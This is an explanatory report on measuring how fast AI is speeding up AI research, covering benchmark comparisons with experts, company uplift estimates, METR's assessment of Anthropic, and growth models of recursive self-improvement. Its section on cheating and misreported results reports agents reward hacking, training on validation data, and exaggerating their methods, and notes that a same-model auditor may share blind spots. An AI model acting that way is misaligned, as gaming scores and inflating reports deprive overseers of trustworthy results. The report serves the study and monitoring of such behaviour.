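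Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that they recruited collaborators who disagreed. The collaborators still differ over whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck with an early idea. A better scaffold might fix the second problem. A run with a different model and scaffold failed in the same ways, which makes it less likely that one badly designed scaffold caused the failures.

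METR found something similar with later models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update that extended the time horizon, also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

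Baig and colleagues tested a narrower kind of judgement by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 percent of the time, and Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so Fable 5's improvement over guessing was a little over a third of the experienced researchers'. The benchmark's answers are based on researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have worked.

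### Why a model can beat experts in one test and fail another

In October 2026, one group found that AI chooses experiments better than experts do, and another found that it could not come up with a decent training method. These results look contradictory. The table shows how the three most informative tests differ.

| Test | What people fixed in advance | How they scored success | Human comparison | Models | Result |
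|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Problem, data and score | Chip hours needed to reach a given score | Best of several experts, with the same budget | Opus 5.5 and 19 others | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |
| Owen and Bye | Problem and score | Share of a published method's gain | A published success | GPT-5.6 Sol; Fable 5 | 15%; 2% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question | Expert review | Authors who had spent months on the question | Opus 4.8 | Both papers rejected |

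Much of the difference comes from how often the agent learns whether its approach is working. *TasteVal* provides a new score after every experiment, so a researcher who reads the scores carefully will improve even with ordinary ideas. An agent looking for a new training method also gets scores, but they are less helpful. Small adjustments to the existing method produce small gains, which encourage more small adjustments, while a truly new method may score badly until most of its parts are in place. The shadow evaluations provided no score, so the agent had to judge for itself whether a result was interesting, and it set its standard too low.

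Which humans the model is compared with matters almost as much. Opus 5.5 was compared with experts who had 40 chip hours and at most 16 hours of preparatory reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was compared with the finished work of a team that had found something worth publishing. A model could easily do better than most researchers over a week and still fall short of the best result a whole field produces in a year.

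The models differ as well. If the multiplier in *TasteVal* doubles every three months, a leading model from six months before Opus 5.5 would have had a multiplier of about 0.6, well below the experts. Some of Opus 4.8's failures may therefore already be out of date. But the newest models also fall short on less tidy work, so age can't explain all the failures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

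Opus 4.8 could do the work a researcher asked for, but it was poor at deciding what work to do. As the Coder in *TasteVal*, it carried out every experiment for both humans and models, and it completed all the engineering in the shadow evaluations.

The results are reasonably consistent. Once someone has turned a research problem into a task with a trustworthy score and quick feedback, the best models can work on it about as well as an expert, and far more cheaply. People still do most of the work of creating such tasks. How much the models' ability matters for self-improvement depends on how much of AI research can take this form. Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid gains in areas such as efficiency, where success is easy to check, but doubt that these gains will add up to explosive progress. Their two case studies cannot settle whether they will, because that depends on how much the remaining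 human work slows down the rest of the research.

### Cheating and misreported results

Agents sometimes get a good score in a way the task forbids. METR looks for this with language models and keyword searches, and several people then check each suspicious attempt. In January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on.

A small amount of undetected cheating can greatly inflate an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent honestly completes 45 percent of eight-hour tasks and passes another 10 percent by cheating. With the curve given earlier and *k* at 0.6, its horizon is about 5.7 hours if METR catches the cheating and 11.2 hours if it doesn't. The difference is nearly a doubling, or more than three months of progress at the recent rate.

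Jaffe and Sherburn had a model audit every attempt, then checked by hand whatever it flagged. The most common violation was training on the validation data. The audit found no cheating in the official entries of four leading models, including Opus 5.5. This is somewhat reassuring, but the auditor was itself built on Opus 5.5. If it shares a blind spot with the model it audits, it could miss some cheating, and the manual check would miss it too because it covered only flagged attempts.

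More capable models don't necessarily cheat less. In the image-classifier speedrun, Fable was best at both the task and specification gaming, also called reward hacking. A model that searches harder for ways to raise a score will also find more illegitimate ones.

Misreporting is a separate problem, and it gets worse as the work becomes more open-ended. In a test scored on hidden data, an agent's description of its method doesn't affect the score, but when the product is a research paper, that description is a large part of the evidence. Epoch's agents exaggerated methods that had achieved a small fraction of the human gain, and Epoch could tell only because it had the human result for comparison. A company looking for an unknown method would have no such result. If it let agents build on one another's reports, an exaggerated result could misdirect many later experiments.

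People can catch this by going through the logs, but doing so is slow. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reviewing the logs of their agents, which had worked for less than a week on each paper.

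## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

Agents that do well in tests don't necessarily make an AI company faster. Someone has to choose their tasks and check their work, and better models depend on chips as well as labour. Estimates of the speed-up inside these companies run from less than 1.5 to about 12, largely because people are measuring different things:

- Activity is the amount that people and agents produce, such as lines of code or experiments.
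- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a human researcher gets done.
- Progress is the rate at which the company's models improve.

Activity is the easiest of these to count, but it can rise a great deal while progress hardly changes.

### From more code to more research

Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one month now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* months, so the total speed-up is

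1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If *s* is 0.4 and *k* is 8, the project takes 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 months, a speed-up of about 1.5. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

This formula assumes that each project needs as much code as before. In practice, people write more code when writing it takes less work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the mix of work had stayed the same, code output would have risen only as much as everything else, or 1.5 times in the example above. If the extra lines are worth as much as the old ones, the eightfold rise means that Anthropic's staff changed how they work.

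Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that this change reveals a good deal about uplift. Kwa uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to relate output to several inputs:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β),

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5, C rises eightfold and O stays the same, then research output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

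The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how well code can substitute for other research work. Kwa also tried a more general function in which this substitutability, σ, can be adjusted. For each value of σ, Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply, assuming researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

| Substitutability (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
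|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (high) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is almost the same whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, people would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other things. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. These differences nearly cancel, partly by luck. For values of σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the rise in code output. This is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of eight.

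Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and Kwa lists several reasons the estimate could be too high. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a mid-range value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. With that increase, a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write code because they enjoy working with agents. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong described a team that can test product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

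That last objection is the hardest to answer because the model relies on people's choices as evidence of value. If people write more code, the model doesn't show whether they do so because it helps or because it is easy. Kwa still estimates Anthropic's uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5.

Even a correct estimate of uplift would overstate the effect on progress, since research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which the overall speed-up is roughly

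(labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would make it twice as fast. This may explain why Anthropic reported eight times as much code but said in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

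The first figure measures who wrote the code, not how much time it saved. If an engineer spends all afternoon correcting an agent's draft, AI may still get credit for most of the lines. The supervision figure is more informative because it concerns the human work that remains. But people presumably delegate the most suitable tasks first, so the other 74 percent may be harder to hand over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Each user in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. The organisation's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of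 human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.

Those 3.1 agent-days are not equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers, because an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails, or wait for an experiment to finish. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it had much more compute than in 2025, so AI can't account for the whole increase.

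Some of OpenAI's less impressive-looking evidence is more persuasive. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel have also fallen, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents probably answer them now, which saves time for both the people who ask and the people who used to help.

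OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of AI research. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. This is partly because the method counts tokens, and deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

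The agents still often need human help with longer tasks. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the exact success rates are less reliable than the general upward trend.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses newer company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. For tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, Naam compares the length predicted from benchmark scores with the length inside OpenAI and Google. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

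Part of that gap may exist because researchers' requests, unlike self-contained benchmark tasks, can leave out context that everyone on the team knows. Naam also extrapolated task lengths from a capability index instead of measuring them directly. But missing context is part of real work, so a gap this large is a good reason not to convert benchmark results directly into estimates of how much work AI can take over. The gap doesn't show that agents save little time, because working with an agent that needs frequent correction can still be faster than working alone.

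### Experiments and surveys

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomize when people may use it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Each developer listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

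The slowdown result is out of date because the trial used early-2025 tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that AI had reduced the original developers' time per task by 18 percent (interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

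METR does not trust these numbers, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the data. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

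METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. The time spent on each task was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment provides only very weak evidence of how much faster.

This problem is likely to get worse as the tools improve, because fewer developers will agree to work without them. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose themselves.

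Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how worthwhile the worker, the team or its leadership would find the work. An engineer might use an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 16, which is a 16-fold gain in speed, but if nobody needed the dashboard, the gain in value is close to zero. According to Kwa, participants in METR's survey work reported an average uplift of about twofold.

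Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March, their median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, and by autumn informal reports put the multiple at about 12. These numbers may be right, since Anthropic's staff use unreleased models and know how to use them well. But the 2025 trial showed that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. METR also judged in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

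### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve, rather than how much work people do, avoids all these difficulties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data that no outsider had previously examined in such depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

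Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free model use, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that donations fund METR and that Anthropic invited the researchers in as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

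METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. An index is useful here because any single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

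p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all three from the models' answers. Two models can then be on the same scale even if they took partly different tests. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

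Bot Mutiny reports METR's central result that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so the uncertainty is greater than the main interval shows. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

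The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in the growth rate. The unreleased models rule out this explanation. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong posts *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

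A jump might come from one unusually large model and not happen again, whereas a steeper line suggests that something is still speeding up the work. In dprkay's version, both happened, and the 1.9 figure overstates the lasting change.

AECI might also miss some of what matters for research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A company that specialises a model for its own research could therefore gain more than a general index would show.

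### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for other reasons, such as buying more chips, hiring more people or finding one very good idea. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

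On the simplest reading, a doubling is a 100 percent increase over the old rate, with 80 percentage points coming from AI and 20 from everything else. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, so AI speeds up the improvement by a factor of about 1.7.

Outsiders can't properly check the 80 percent figure. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that it relied on redacted evidence, and it described that evidence in general terms. It also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the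 cause.

Anthropic had been raising its estimate over the same period. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that account, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

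The agreement between METR and Anthropic only modestly supports the estimate, because both used Anthropic's data. Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some of its staff had expected less. The acceleration is probably real and AI probably accounts for a large part of it, but 80 percent is an informed guess.

### What faster progress implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling progress takes far more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three stages:

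1. Models improve through both more training compute and better software, and researchers mainly speed up the software. If software normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplies two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
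3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months, researchers need still more help just to keep up the new pace, so Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. That would speed up research more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would need coordinating and get in one another's way.

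The figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, though neither number is reliable enough for the match to mean much. Greenblatt's rule gives a much smaller answer. A doubling due entirely to AI would need an uplift of about 3.5, and a factor of 1.7 would need only about 2.5, which is also Kwa's estimate for coding agents. Most of the disagreement comes from how each method treats compute. Cotra separates the compute used for training from the compute used for experiments, while Kwa applies Greenblatt's rule to research and development as a whole. The same measured progress could therefore mean that researchers are a few times more productive or about ten times more productive.

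### An earlier acceleration

AI progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI studied four measures of capability: its own index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

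Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit each of the three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On Epoch AI's index, the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

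WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation because it covers only well-specified tasks.

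Epoch attributes the earlier acceleration to a new way of training and running models, which came well before AI wrote most of the code at these companies. A faster trend alone is therefore weak evidence of automation, because another new training method could also produce one.

The shift to reasoning models also complicates METR's comparison because it happened during METR's baseline period. The baseline would be too low if it included months of slower growth, and too high if it included a one-off jump. A rough check suggests the errors are not large. dprkay reads the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the baseline was about 15 points a year. This is close to the 14 points a year Epoch found for reasoning models, assuming the two indexes use similar scales, so METR does not seem to have compared Anthropic's recent progress with an unusually slow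 period.

### More telling measurements

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They don't think any single metric is enough. Several would help reduce the uncertainties above.

Data on how researchers divide their time would be especially useful. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code could mean that researchers now spend either 17 or 83 percent of their time coding, and the two figures imply very different speed-ups per hour. Time records would show which is closer to the truth. They could also show whether researchers now spend their time choosing research directions or checking what agents produce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outside groups could develop the time-tracking software.

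Another metric is the capital share, the portion of research spending that goes to things like compute rather than staff. If AI were replacing researchers, this share should rise. But it would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger training runs, so interpreting it requires data on headcount and on how the company uses its compute. If a company spent far more on running agents, stopped hiring researchers and kept improving its models, that would be much better evidence of automation than a report of more code alone.

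None of this shows whether people could leave the process. To find out, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend tracking how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions and what AI systems are allowed to do without asking. They also want companies to check past work and count the AI mistakes that human reviewers missed. They would be particularly worried if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. A company could also compare the speed-up in its safety teams with the speed-up elsewhere, to see whether AI is accelerating work on capabilities more than work on safety.

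Much of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could give it confidentially to auditors or governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Companies can also publish some of it themselves, as OpenAI did in a November update on how its researchers use their time, how its spending on agents compares with its labour costs, and how its models score on its own version of Epoch's index.

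## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

People still do part of the research at every AI company, so measurements taken there can't show what would happen if people stopped doing it. Economists study that question with a growth model that assumes full automation, meaning that AI systems do all of the research. They use it to work out whether successive improvements would come faster or slower. The simplest version also assumes that compute, data and slow experiments never hold the systems back, which favors a speedup.

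### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues based their range of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers at OpenAI on a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). The method uses OpenAI's tokens per day and the tokens in a day of human work, and Epoch AI estimated each in two ways. For OpenAI's tokens per day, it got 10 to 100 trillion from the chips OpenAI used to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, and about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's message traffic, which is within that range.

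The number of tokens in a day of human work is much harder to estimate. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day takes about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million workers. If the estimate is instead based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks, a day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined these estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

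Better software makes this workforce grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. The workforce would grow 100-fold in about two years at the slowest of those rates and in about eight months at the fastest, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

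### The growth equation

To model the feedback loop, Chan and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. One can think of A as efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half as much compute.

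The exponent λ measures how the rate of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate if λ is 1 and less than doubles it if λ is below 1, usually because researchers duplicate one another's work.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas are to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Its effect is clearest in the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves per month. Dividing both sides by A gives

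growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 1, the rate halves every time A doubles. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have likewise needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

Full automation changes what happens to E. If better software halves the cost of running an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

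growth rate = c × A^(λ−β),

where c = k^λ. Everything now depends on which exponent is larger. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software gets better, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β.

The loop speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

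In the long run, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of software quality, and each doubling of software quality then doubles the research effort. If r is 1.4, one doubling of research effort leads to 1.4 more, those lead to almost two, and so on. If r is 0.8, each round produces fewer doublings than the one before.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the workforce. Starting with 200 million automated researchers instead of 2 million changes k, and therefore the initial speed, but not whether the loop accelerates. The large uncertainty in the token calculation therefore matters less than it seems to.

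The assumption that E is proportional to A matters more. It is exactly true if A measures how efficiently a model runs. But if A measures how efficiently a developer can train a model, the gain is a more capable system, and someone has to decide how many extra researchers that capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional exchange and call that assumption potentially questionable.

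### One loop that speeds up and one that fades

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or 76 percent, as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the compute needed to train a model. The first nine doublings then take

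4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

A loop can also improve its software and still fade. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before.

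| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd doubling | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | About 17 months | About 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times as fast | 0.3 times as fast |

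Even in the fading case, the software is 512 times better after a little over six years and keeps improving without limit. "Fading" only means that the percentage gain per month shrinks. An AI company could therefore automate all its research, benefit enormously and never experience anything like an explosion.

The 17-month figure could change a lot even if r stayed the same. The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last instead of 76 percent, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

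A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed that λ could not exceed 1. The example starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones. If the workforce suddenly grew 1,000-fold, a λ of 1.40 would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast.

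No research organisation could work like that, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in this example.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

The values of λ and β in the example are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025). The paper's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI (computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models). Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the loop could easily fade in either field.

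Estimating r requires knowing how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved in response. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. For software they had only an average growth rate over the whole period, so they assumed steady progress. With so little data, λ and β are very uncertain individually, though Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

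They also tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, research compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it a weight of 0.67. Dividing the growth in output by the weighted growth in inputs gives

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate is just below the threshold and only half the estimate for language models based on papers. Changing how research effort is counted is enough to change the prediction from an explosion to a slow fade.

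There are several reasons why the true value could be lower than the estimates based on papers:

- Compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some software gains, such as those from the transformer, are large only at high levels of training compute, so r would be lower if the stock of chips stayed fixed.
- If A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would plausibly have grown more slowly, which would also lower r.

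Other problems could make the true value higher:

- Most estimates leave out post-training and scaffolds, where much of the recent progress has happened.
- Company data omit academic researchers, whose ideas the companies use. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would mean that less growth in effort produced the same progress.
- A more capable system may be worth far more than its share of extra researchers, since numbers can't always make up for ability.

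Some errors could make the estimates either too high or too low. Counting only papers on language models misses useful ideas from computer vision, but adding every computer vision paper would include much irrelevant work. All the estimates concern training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently the models run, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

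Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. That is a reasonable reading of the paper counts, but the OpenAI data suggest r is close to 1, so a small error in either direction would change the outcome. The estimates also assume that extra researchers are useful without extra compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of r would fall below 1 if compute supplied two thirds of research effort. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports conflicting results from two versions of a model designed to determine how much compute matters.

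### A loop that still includes people

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also applies before full automation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three numbers:

1. How much software efficiency improves in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent. They estimate 1 percent, because both have roughly tripled each year.
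2. How much AI capability rises when software efficiency improves by 1 percent. They estimate 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. How much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence about this.

For the loop to sustain itself, a 1 percent improvement in software has to lead to at least another 1 percent. Each 1 percent improvement adds 0.065 points of capability, so a full point has to increase research effort by at least 1/0.065, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would have been in a self-sustaining loop if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

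Cunningham and colleagues think the actual gain was smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in output. That figure is probably too high, but even if it were accurate, each point would have raised output by only about 9 percent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

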